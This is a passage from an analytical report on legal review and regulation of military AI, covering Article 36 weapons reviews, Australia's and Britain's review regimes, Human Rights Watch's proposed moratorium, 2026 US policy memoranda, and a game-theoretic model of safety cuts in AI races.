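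Article 36 also covers law that is not specifically about weapons. If an army plans to watch a whole city with an AI system, Buchan thinks the reviewer should consider the inhabitants' right to privacy. The reviewer could then require commanders to think about limiting how widely, how long and how intensively they watch. The United Kingdom and Norway also consider law that may apply in the near future, which can help them avoid buying a weapon that a treaty is about to restrict.

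In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force explains that a traditional review does not normally cover the targeting rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A soldier can use the same rifle lawfully or unlawfully, so the reviewer checks that the rifle can be used lawfully and leaves compliance with those rules to commanders and soldiers. An autonomous weapon's software does part of what the soldier used to do. Copeland argues that the reviewer must therefore examine whether the software can select and attack targets within the rules. Vestner and Borgesano take the same position.

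This weakens the claim that the existing procedure is enough. A state could follow the traditional steps faithfully and conclude that a weapon can be used lawfully, yet not examine closely how its software would choose targets. The defence of weapons review is much more convincing if it refers to the expanded kind.

### How test results become limits on use

Buchan illustrates the expanded kind with an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and attacks targets using preset criteria. In tests, it tells fighters from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but is far less accurate at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. Buchan suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they send out the vehicle only in conditions where its use would comply with the principle of distinction.

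He gives no figures, so suppose that the vehicle mistakes 1 civilian in 1,000 for a fighter in the good conditions and 1 in 20 in the bad ones. If each patrol passes 400 civilians, the vehicle would wrongly select, on average, 20 civilians per patrol in the bad conditions and two every five patrols in the good ones.

The reviewer then needs to know how the army expects to use the vehicle. If the plan is to chase retreating troops through villages in winter, the bad results apply to normal use, and the reviewer should probably reject the plan. The army might instead use the vehicle to guard the inside of a fenced airfield, on tarmac and at walking pace. The good results would then be the relevant ones, and there would be few civilians to misidentify.

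For uses between these two, the reviewer can make approval conditional on a maximum speed, a list of permitted surfaces and a minimum visibility. Engineers can build some of these limits into the vehicle. A speed limiter, for example, works even if a tired commander forgets the checklist. The visibility limit is harder to build in, because fog can come down during a patrol, and someone must then be able to stop the vehicle. The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let a human user monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time.

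Speed, ground and weather all changed together in the example's tests, so the tests do not show how the vehicle performs when it drives slowly on a good road in heavy rain. A careful reviewer would ask for more tests or forbid every untested combination. Copeland recommends testing in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation, because this may show that a system can perform a function lawfully in one setting but not in another.

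Even with complete results, the reviewer would not know what error rate to accept, because the law of war does not set one. Copeland asks reviewers to identify the standard of compliance that each function has to meet, so someone has to choose one. A reviewer might reject a rate of two wrongly selected civilians in five patrols, or might accept it if soldiers would do worse. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out this vehicle regardless of its error rate or the weather.

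Reviewers have long been able to attach conditions to ordinary weapons. The ICRC's 2006 guide discusses a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which commanders may be unable to use lawfully against a target among civilians. The guide tells reviewers to attach conditions that the armed forces can write into their rules of engagement. Buchan applies the same approach to the Where's Daddy? system. Striking people at home obviously endangers their families and neighbours, so he would require commanders to estimate the civilian harm carefully before each attack. They would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

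### Australia's guide and the argument over continuous review

The ICRC's guide is now 20 years old, and its replacement is late. The ICRC's blog reported in October 2016 that an update was under way, and *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist, also said one was on the way. In September 2024 the ICRC wrote that it had decided to "embark on a project to update the guide", partly to deal with new technologies. In August 2026, the ICRC's page for the guide still showed no newer edition.

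In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Lauren Sanders and Copeland asked whether the traditional method was sufficient for autonomous weapons. Australia's Department of Defence issued a revised guide to legal review in April 2024. Its first part sets out definitions and responsibilities, and its second explains the traditional steps to the legal officers who carry them out.

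The third part adds what Copeland calls a functional review for new technology, including autonomous weapons. Reviewers identify the targeting functions the software performs and the rules that govern each one. They then obtain performance data, analyse the legal risk in each setting where the army expects to use the system, and decide how much human control the system needs to be lawful. Australia planned to test this review for 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by early 2026.

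The guide also extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Copeland describes three stages, in which lawyers tell the designers at the outset what the law requires, decide before any use in armed conflict whether the weapon is lawful, and then monitor whether it remains so.

Buchan bases his objection to continuous review on the word "new" in Article 36. He reads it as covering an existing weapon only when the weapon changes materially. He would also require another review when the state's legal obligations change.

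Other authorities set similar thresholds. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, requires a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't change the operational effects. In the US Army, the original legal opinion lapses when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. The British defence ministry has set a lower threshold, promising a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

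McKee and Colclough describe a scenario that shows how hard these thresholds are to apply. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers imagined an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The other side retrains its software to recognise the disguised tanks, perhaps within hours. The intended use has not changed, because the weapon still attacks tanks. But the retrained model might also start to select farm vehicles that carry tyres, and only testing would reveal this.

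The two lawyers worry that a central office in the United States could not keep up with such changes. They suggest that legal advisers in individual units could carry out preliminary reviews, or that headquarters could approve a basic system and let lawyers in the theatre review modifications. They also want the army to define more strictly when retraining requires a new review. These proposals would put legal advice closer to the people making the changes, but would also leave more decisions to lawyers who work for commanders who want to use the weapon soon.

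Buchan and the Australian guide disagree less than they first appear to. A material-change test requires some monitoring, because someone has to notice that the system has changed, but monitoring need not mean repeating the full legal analysis every week. Systems that keep learning in service are the main difficulty, since their behaviour can change without anyone deciding to modify them. The ICRC would require a new review in some of these cases, but an army will not find out about them unless it monitors its systems.

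Buchan's position is the more natural reading of the word "new", but Australia's is a more sensible way to manage software that its makers keep retraining. If Goussac and Liivoja are right about Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, that article might require a state to do the monitoring even if Article 36 does not.

### Whether weapons review can be stricter than civilian assessment

Supporters of weapons review can also argue that it is sometimes the stricter check. The EU AI Act bans a fixed list of practices and allows most other systems onto the market once their providers meet its requirements. A weapons reviewer can find any weapon unlawful, including one no legislator anticipated, and the state is then barred from using it. The reviewer also applies all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Review begins when the state first studies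 the weapon, which may be years before anyone could buy it.

Weapons reviews may reassure other governments too. Goussac and Liivoja point out that military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National reviews are therefore a state's main way to show that it can use its systems lawfully. A state could keep individual results secret and still disclose when it reviews systems and against which standards. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, other member states can ask a state about its procedures. France has proposed that states exchange information about them and agree on best practices.

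Australia has organised three international meetings of experts for this purpose. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national practices, according to a summary in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

These strengths are real, but they depend on the review being thorough. Buchan also points out that Article 36 requires only a legal review, not a technical review of how efficiently a weapon works, an ethical review, a policy review of when to use it, or an economic review of whether it is worth the money. If the armed vehicle breaks down every ten kilometres, that is a matter for the army's engineers and accountants. The legal reviewer has no reason to object unless the breakdowns make unlawful harm more likely.

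Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or reject the system. A determined reviewer could therefore demand more evidence than many civilian assessors do, but Article 36 does not specify any tests, so a less determined one could ask for very little.

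Goussac and Liivoja also point out that a weapons review applies existing law and cannot settle what that law ought to be, including how much human involvement it should require. Because each state conducts its own reviews, the process also does little to bring states to a common interpretation of the law. Two governments could accept the same test results for the armed vehicle and still disagree about whether a machine may select a person to shoot. The ICRC therefore insists that even robust reviews are no substitute for international limits on autonomous weapons.

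Some governments that promote weapons review have been less keen on such limits. *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), by the Australian campaign group SafeGround, reports that Australia was among the states that tried to narrow a 2024 United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. SafeGround wants Australia to support a binding treaty instead of resisting new law. Australia's support for weapons review is consistent with its resistance to new law, since a government that trusts its own reviews has less reason to want new rules. It is harder to expect people in other countries to trust those reviews, because they cannot see the results.

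## The view that the exclusions leave a dangerous gap

Critics of the exclusions start with the people an AI system might hurt. Suppose the hypothetical company's vision model wrongly flags a family near an EU border. Once the postponed duties apply, the company will have had to assess the system, and Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a national authority. Now suppose an army's drone uses the same model, mistakes the family's farm truck for a military vehicle and destroys it. The Act did not require anyone to test the model for that use. If army lawyers carried out a weapons review, the survivors will probably never see it, and they cannot complain under the Act.

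The critics conclude that the systems able to do the most harm face the fewest outside checks. This slightly overstates the outside checks in civilian law, because the company assesses its own border system. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes an "accountability gap", in which opaque software, licensed for classified use, makes it hard for victims to obtain redress. The organisation wants states to create accessible ways to seek a remedy.

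### Human Rights Watch's argument, step by step

Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for United Nations talks on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026. The briefing focuses on decision-support systems and leaves out autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

People who hold this view argue first that armed forces adopt AI faster than anyone can test it. Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary software will behave as specified, but such proofs are hard to produce for systems with probabilistic outputs. Testers rely instead on simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system can fail. Yet under the law of war, attackers should be able to foresee the effects of their weapons well enough to verify targets and limit civilian harm. Human Rights Watch infers that an attacker who cannot anticipate a system's effects breaks the law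 by using it, even if no civilian is hurt. On that reading, an army cannot make up for poor testing by promising to withdraw a system that goes wrong.

The briefing also covers speed. Suppose five analysts each need 30 minutes to check a proposed target, so together they can check 80 in an eight-hour shift. If new software proposes 800 per shift, they have three minutes for each, unless the army keeps the 30-minute check and leaves most of the proposals unused. The time available partly determines which precautions count as feasible, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chose to work at three minutes per target cannot later use lack of time as an excuse.

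Finally, Human Rights Watch argues that decision support weakens the judgment it is supposed to help. People tend to defer to a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. They also often cannot find out how the machine produced it, because the model is opaque, the training data is secret or nobody documented the system properly. An officer who reads "military vehicle, 94 per cent" cannot tell from the screen that the training images included hardly any farm trucks. The officer then applies the law to information that may be wrong and that he or she cannot test.

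The evidence for these claims is uneven. On testing, the briefing's clearest timetable is for ASGARD, a British digital targeting system. The government announced it in October 2024 and signed contracts in January 2025, and the army tried a prototype at a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. That was fast, but it was an exercise, and the timetable does not show that anyone skipped a test. The claim that inadequate testing makes lawful use impossible is a legal inference. It is convincing for a system whose behaviour nobody has measured, but less so for one that engineers have partly tested, since armies have never understood their ordinary weapons perfectly either.

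The increase in speed is well documented, partly because governments advertise it. The British defence ministry presented ASGARD as cutting the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes, and American officials credited AI with much of the pace of their 2026 air campaign against Iran. There is much less evidence that speed displaced precautions. For the Iran campaign, the briefing reports only that some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths on over-reliance on AI.

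The claim about judgment has the most direct support. Human Rights Watch had investigated four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The briefing also cites +972 Magazine's report that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender marked. Human Rights Watch concluded that the four tools increased the risk of unlawful attacks, but not that they caused particular ones. The evidence also does not show how well the same officers would have judged without the software.

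### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch wants states to immediately stop using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". The demand comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found. States could resume once every system was predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, used reliable and lawfully gathered data, and worked at a speed and scale that users could mentally keep up with. People would also have to make informed, deliberate decisions about life and death. In the meantime, Human Rights Watch wants states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force.

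The condition about explanations could turn the moratorium into a permanent ban, because many neural networks may never qualify if "explainable" means that someone can give the reasons for each output. Careful testing might be enough if the word means that users know when the system tends to fail. The briefing leaves both readings open.

The word "basis" is also open to argument. An officer might receive a ranked list of vehicles, check one on a live camera feed and order a strike. The army could then say that the camera feed was the basis for the decision, even though nobody would have looked at that vehicle without the list. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, make a similar demand on behalf of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision. They want states to halt AI-driven target recommendations until there are rules, and this halt would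 cover the list regardless of what the officer does next. They also want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems.

Some governments reply that AI could protect civilians. Guyot and Moyes answer that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh harm people have suffered. This is a good reply to a government that offers only hypothetical benefits, but a weaker argument against software that only warns officers about civilians near a target, which a moratorium on target recommendations would arguably still allow.

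Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons does not imply support for this moratorium. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 countries favour such a treaty and that more than 70 were ready to negotiate from an existing draft. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Decision-support systems are the subject of the separate United Nations talks for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing.

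### Applying civilian law to armed forces

Critics who want permanent rules can pursue two remedies. Legislators could narrow or end the exclusions so that civilian law covers military AI. Or they could keep the exclusions and create a separate regime for armed forces that borrows features of civilian law, such as risk classes, documentation, incident reports and independent testers.

In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) supports changing the AI Act. He lists the military exclusion among the gaps that leave "room for future action", along with the exceptions for open-source models and the high threshold for treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. ECNL's proposal to make governments justify each national security use would have narrowed the exclusion without ending it. Legislators could also keep weapons outside the Act but cover military software for supply, payroll and recruitment.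 The American memorandum M-25-21 already makes roughly this distinction.

Opponents object that a civilian authority would lack the necessary security clearance. An inspector who tests a targeting model learns where it fails, and that information would be valuable to an enemy. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from the EU body that supports military cooperation, warns that rules on transparency and accountability have to be balanced against secrecy and rapid decision-making. Critics can reply that governments already clear outsiders, including the contractors who build these systems, and could clear inspectors too. Each extra inspector would add some risk of a leak, which governments could limit by keeping the number small.

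A second objection is that civilian assessors know little about war. An expert in judging hospital software may not know how a tank crew hides from a drone. But defence ministries are short of expertise too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on its own AI governance, calls the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff the most significant challenge its organisations identified. An assessor also doesn't need to understand camouflage to check software that counts trucks or screens job applicants.

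Legal power is the hardest problem, at least for the EU, because a government that opposed a wider AI Act could challenge it in court under the treaty clause on national security. A national parliament can legislate for its own army without this obstacle. Critics may therefore have a better chance with national parliaments than with the EU, though the result could be 27 different sets of rules.

Even if all these problems were solved, an army would still need a weapons review to judge whether it could use a weapon lawfully. The need for that review does not show why the army should be exempt from the civilian assessment.

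### Building a separate military regime

A European Defence Agency white paper sets out what a regime for military AI might look like. A volunteer working group wrote it, and ten of the 16 named authors came from companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. The paper does not bind member states.

The working group wants engineers to assess a system's risks before the critical design review, while they can still change the design cheaply, and to link each risk to measurable properties. For the vision model, the risk might be that it mistakes loaded farm trucks for military vehicles. The relevant properties include generalisation, meaning how accurate the model is on inputs unlike its training data, and how completely the data covers the conditions in which the army expects to use the model. The designers would add safeguards, testers would measure the same properties again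 to see whether the safeguards worked, and the military customer would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The measurements would continue during trials and in service.

The white paper also explains why an army could not simply copy civilian tests. Regulators define the conditions an airliner flies in and seldom change them, whereas an enemy may change a military system's conditions to make it fail. The working group therefore expects armed forces to rely more on checks during use, such as monitors that detect when a system has left the conditions it was designed for and switch it to a safer mode. Elsewhere, though, the white paper plays down deception, calling painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" while autonomous vehicles still struggle to cross country without satellite navigation. An army that wants to buy a targeting model now should probably follow the first passage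 and plan for an enemy who tries to make the model fail.

The United Kingdom already has a regime of this kind. The Ministry of Defence's internal directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers target recognition, command software, logistics planning and language models used in human resources, but not low-risk office tools.

JSP 936 distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects, which offers an answer to the argument that risk assessment makes no sense for a weapon meant to kill. Teams must identify everyone a system may affect, including civilians and targets, and assess the impact on each group. An assessor can therefore record the danger to a nearby market as a risk without recording the destruction of a tank as a defect.

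Each use of AI receives one of five ethical risk ratings, which determines who must approve it. The organisation concerned, such as the Army, can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers.

The technical duties resemble those in civilian law. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification, and must reserve the verification data for a separate team. They must test the system in unusual conditions as well as normal ones. When they retrain a model, they must test both its old and new behaviour. This would apply to the software retrained to recognise tanks disguised with tyres. Users must monitor performance. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has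 reviewed it.

The directive also leaves considerable room for exceptions. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. For large or ethically risky projects, an independent ethics check is recommended but not required. In its covering note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

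Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, approach the problem as machine-learning researchers and military scholars. They worry about civilians and accidental escalation, but also that governments will restrict AI research if military uses get out of hand. They would apply extra oversight to a system that meets two criteria:

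1. It cannot function without machine learning or similar AI methods, and these create risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. The AI helps to select targets or apply force with some autonomy, or advises on doing so, whether or not a human supervises it.

The vision model would qualify when it guides an armed drone or ranks targets, but not when it counts trucks. Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that homes in on radar signals, would not qualify because its tracking is simple and predictable. Unlike many definitions of autonomous weapons, the test covers decision support. It also excludes older weapons that those definitions often include.

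The researchers make five recommendations. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to human soldiers. They want treaties or international norms to define when civilian AI infrastructure becomes a lawful military target, and they want research institutions to publish rules that separate civilian from military work. Their main proposal for reviewing weapons is a voluntary international body that would set and update testing standards, including how well a system must perform when conditions change. For example, a model tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics even if its training data included tropical images.

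Such standards would fill a gap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 asks for a fresh review after a substantial update to a model but does not define "substantial". They consider Britain's 2024 guidance stronger, but say it does not settle how to validate a model that keeps adapting. Unlike Human Rights Watch, they would put performance in realistic conditions ahead of explanations of how a model works. JSP 936 takes a similar position, on the ground that explaining an individual decision can be impossible.

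### Whether a ministry can mark its own work

Under all these designs, the state that wants a system also judges it. Britain's JSP 936, for example, bases the level of approval on the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. A team that is confident in its safeguards can therefore rate a dangerous system as moderate risk, which keeps the decision inside its own organisation. Senior officials may never see the cases in which that confidence was misplaced.

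The UK Ministry of Defence published its first account of the new arrangements in October 2025. Seventeen defence organisations had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, who must supply a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage" and said these officers do not test or certify systems. An ethics panel that includes outside critics has met ten times since 2021, but it only gives advice. The account names no AI system, so readers cannot tell whether any has failed an assessment.

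Outsiders cannot easily check the method either. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, which accompanies a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, says the duty to monitor performance has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. It warns that a model that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

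Supporters of a military regime can answer that people other than those who want a system can check it. A ministry could give its testers a separate chain of command, or hire outside firms with security clearance. The British ministry itself says it needs external challenge to avoid complacency. Finding the testers may take time. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that supply and demand for such services are both limited. Demand would presumably grow if the ministry made independent checks compulsory.

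International standards would help less with independence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that their proposed body could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they would also let each government test its systems with its own staff and withhold sensitive details. The auditors might then see little more than the government's summary of its results.

Incident reports may be a more promising way to give outsiders some oversight, because they record what a system did after its approval. The British ministry says early examples suggest that having local officers report AI incidents and pass serious concerns upwards is a model for success. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviewing operations afterwards. A ministry could publish the number and type of incidents without revealing how to defeat a system. But the reports would depend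 on soldiers noticing errors, which is difficult when their only evidence that a truck was military is the software's label.

Even a well-run military regime would not satisfy some critics. Guyot and Moyes complain that international talks have so far produced a "broadly permissive framework" that risks validating a slide towards automated violence. They want targeting software to stop until there are rules, whereas JSP 936 allows development to continue while the ministry works out how to comply. The ministry accepts that some ideas for AI systems may be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could make any given idea acceptable by following the directive.

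## The view that military rivalry justifies lighter review

Critics of the exclusions want armed forces to check AI systems more thoroughly before using them. Supporters of lighter review argue that the delay from these checks also causes deaths. Suppose ten enemy drones attack a base each month and its existing defences stop five, while a new AI system would stop eight. During a six-month review, 18 drones would get through that the new system would have stopped.

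The same camp argues that if one army spends those six months on a review and its enemy does not, the enemy may have the better defences when fighting starts. Slow reviews also leave soldiers with outdated software. If a company releases a better model every three months and an army takes six months to approve each one, its soldiers will always be two versions behind. If an enemy disguised its tanks with tyres, it would benefit from every week the army spent approving software that could recognise the disguised tanks.

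Someone could accept that weapons review is a poor substitute for civilian assessment and still think a country in an arms race can't risk filling the gap the exclusions leave. The US government made this case in two documents in 2026.

### The Pentagon's January memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a 9 January memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

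Hegseth directs officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring, security approvals for software, and "test and evaluation and certification". The mention of testing could mean removing obstacles to testing, or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

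The memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can therefore set aside the Pentagon's own rules, though not acts of Congress. Those rules include the American rules on weapons review and Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth neither mentions nor exempts. A waiver would not release anyone from the law of war, but soldiers might then use a weapon that nobody had checked against that law.

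Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. One of seven priority projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy systems. Other measures cover usage and effect on missions, but Hegseth does not ask for error rates or estimates of civilian harm.

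Statutory requirements still apply, and any use must still be lawful. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. This wording removes restrictions that a supplier might impose beyond the law, which makes lawyers' judgment of what is lawful more important.

The memorandum does not estimate how much delay testing causes compared with contracting or hiring. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how much time the Pentagon would gain by testing less.

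### The presidential order of June

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Without giving examples, it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

The order tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which it doesn't list, and to speed up purchasing so that staff get the most advanced models. It also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, ending the framework that had stood in for civilian checks on American national security systems. Officials had 90 days to write a new policy, which should match the civilian rules, including memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Using the civilian rules as the starting point suggests that the administration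 did not want to free military AI from them altogether, but "to the extent appropriate" leaves a lot of room for exceptions.

The order still requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to apply "rigorous" measures that include technical testing. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". For the hypothetical company's vision model, that could mean testing it in snow even if the army planned to use it only in summer. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties.

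Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for technical testing, and the order includes plans for a national security AI test range if Congress funds it. These provisions could make testing faster and better, since each office would no longer have to invent its own method. But the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person harmed by an untested system could not sue under it.

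Commentators interpret the order differently. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, goes further and says the order pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the order "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and treats it as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on AI companies.

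The claim "nor acceleration" is hard to reconcile with an order whose policy section begins with a promise to accelerate AI. Small Wars Journal describes the order's priorities better, although the order keeps more of the duty to test than "speed over caution" implies. EPIC's complaint is strongest on enforcement, because the same agencies that must adopt AI quickly also decide whether they have protected people's rights.

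A later Pentagon memorandum applies the argument about delay to drone defence. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth told officials on 28 September to treat any delay in approving defences against drones as an operational risk. He wants to cut security approvals from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems". A task force will also collect technical data and common hazard assessments for use in weapon safety reviews. If one service has measured how far a jammer interferes with aircraft radios, another need not spend months measuring it again. This is a more careful case for speed than the January memorandum's, because it shortens approval but still requires testing.

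### A mathematical model of a race

Neither Hegseth nor Trump explains why a race should make less caution rational. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a formal explanation. They modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but suggest that the model can apply to other technologies where the first to succeed gains a large advantage. It has these parts:

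- There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
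- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*.

If two bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, do not know how capable either side is and both start with safety of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.8, so the cut gains the team about 0.008. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is about 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same for the same reason.

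They stop at 0.5, where the gain from another cut would equal the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The two enemies therefore face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. In general, each team's safety at equilibrium is *µ* / (*en*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If the two enemies' enmity were 0.75, each would choose safety of about 0.67, and at 0.5 each would choose total safety. With five bitter enemies instead of two, safety would fall to 0.2.

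The same rules show what happens when the two bitter enemies make other choices.

| First team's safety | Second team's safety | First team's chance of winning | Value to the first team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.125 | about 44% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 0 | about 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0% |

The model does not support skipping review, even in a bitter race. Supporters of lighter review can point to the second row, where a team that insists on total safety against a less careful rival will usually lose and halve its expected value. But a team that drops every precaution does worse, because it nearly always wins the race and always causes a disaster when it does.

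Both teams do best if both choose total safety, which doubles their expected utility compared with the equilibrium. But each could gain by cutting its safety slightly while the other kept its word, so neither has a reason to maintain total safety on trust. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects and considering agreements that let teams leave the equilibrium. Their model supports agreed limits more than unilateral haste, provided each side can tell whether the other is complying.

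In the model, if the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. A bitter enemy with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with a lead of 0.6 chooses 0.6. Hegseth writes that the United States must "build on its lead". In the model, a country with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut precautions than one whose rival is close behind. However, shared knowledge of capabilities raises the overall chance of disaster for two bitter enemies from a half to two-thirds, because they sometimes find out that they are almost level.

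### How well the model fits military AI

The model assumes a single race with one winner. Armies buy many systems over many years, and a country would not usually lose a war because its truck-recognition software arrived three months late. The assumption fits better for the kind of AI the model was built to describe, where a single advance might give one side a lasting advantage.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everybody. But a faulty targeting system might mostly kill civilians in another country, and the government that fielded it might count those deaths for less than its own losses. That government would have even more reason to cut precautions than the model predicts.

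When *µ* is high, skill decides the race and cutting precautions gains little. At *µ* = 2, even two bitter enemies choose total safety. If slow contracting and hiring cause most of the Pentagon's delays, the real situation may be closer to that case, and officials could move much faster without testing any less.

Finally, a team in the model can win with an AI that is likely to fail. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system has to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. This is especially true of weapons, which have to work while an enemy tries to make them fail.

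### Whether unreliable weapons win wars

Suppose the new system at the base under drone attack stops eight drones in ten in dry weather but only two in ten in rain. If the army replaces its old defences without testing for this, three extra drones will get through in every rainy month, as many as each month of delay would have let through. A commander who wants to protect the base therefore needs to know how the system performs in rain, whatever they think of civilian regulation.

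This reply doesn't justify every check. If the test in the rain takes two weeks and paperwork takes the other five and a half months, the army should keep the test and cut the paperwork. A reviewer might also let the base use the new system alongside the old one while testing continues, which would make the worst failures less likely and give soldiers some of the benefit sooner.

There is good evidence that China, America's main rival, is developing military AI. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces since 2022. The requests show China building prototypes to pilot combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. But because procurement requests only cover what an army wants to buy, they don't show how China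 tests these systems. The researchers also suggest that China's leaders are motivated by distrust of their own officers as well as by rivalry.

The American documents, however, treat reliability as a military need. The June order calls for research into reliability "in fulfillment of mission requirements", and the September memorandum reserves its fastest approvals for systems that have passed tests. Some suppliers share the concern. According to Hiebert, the AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could ensure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

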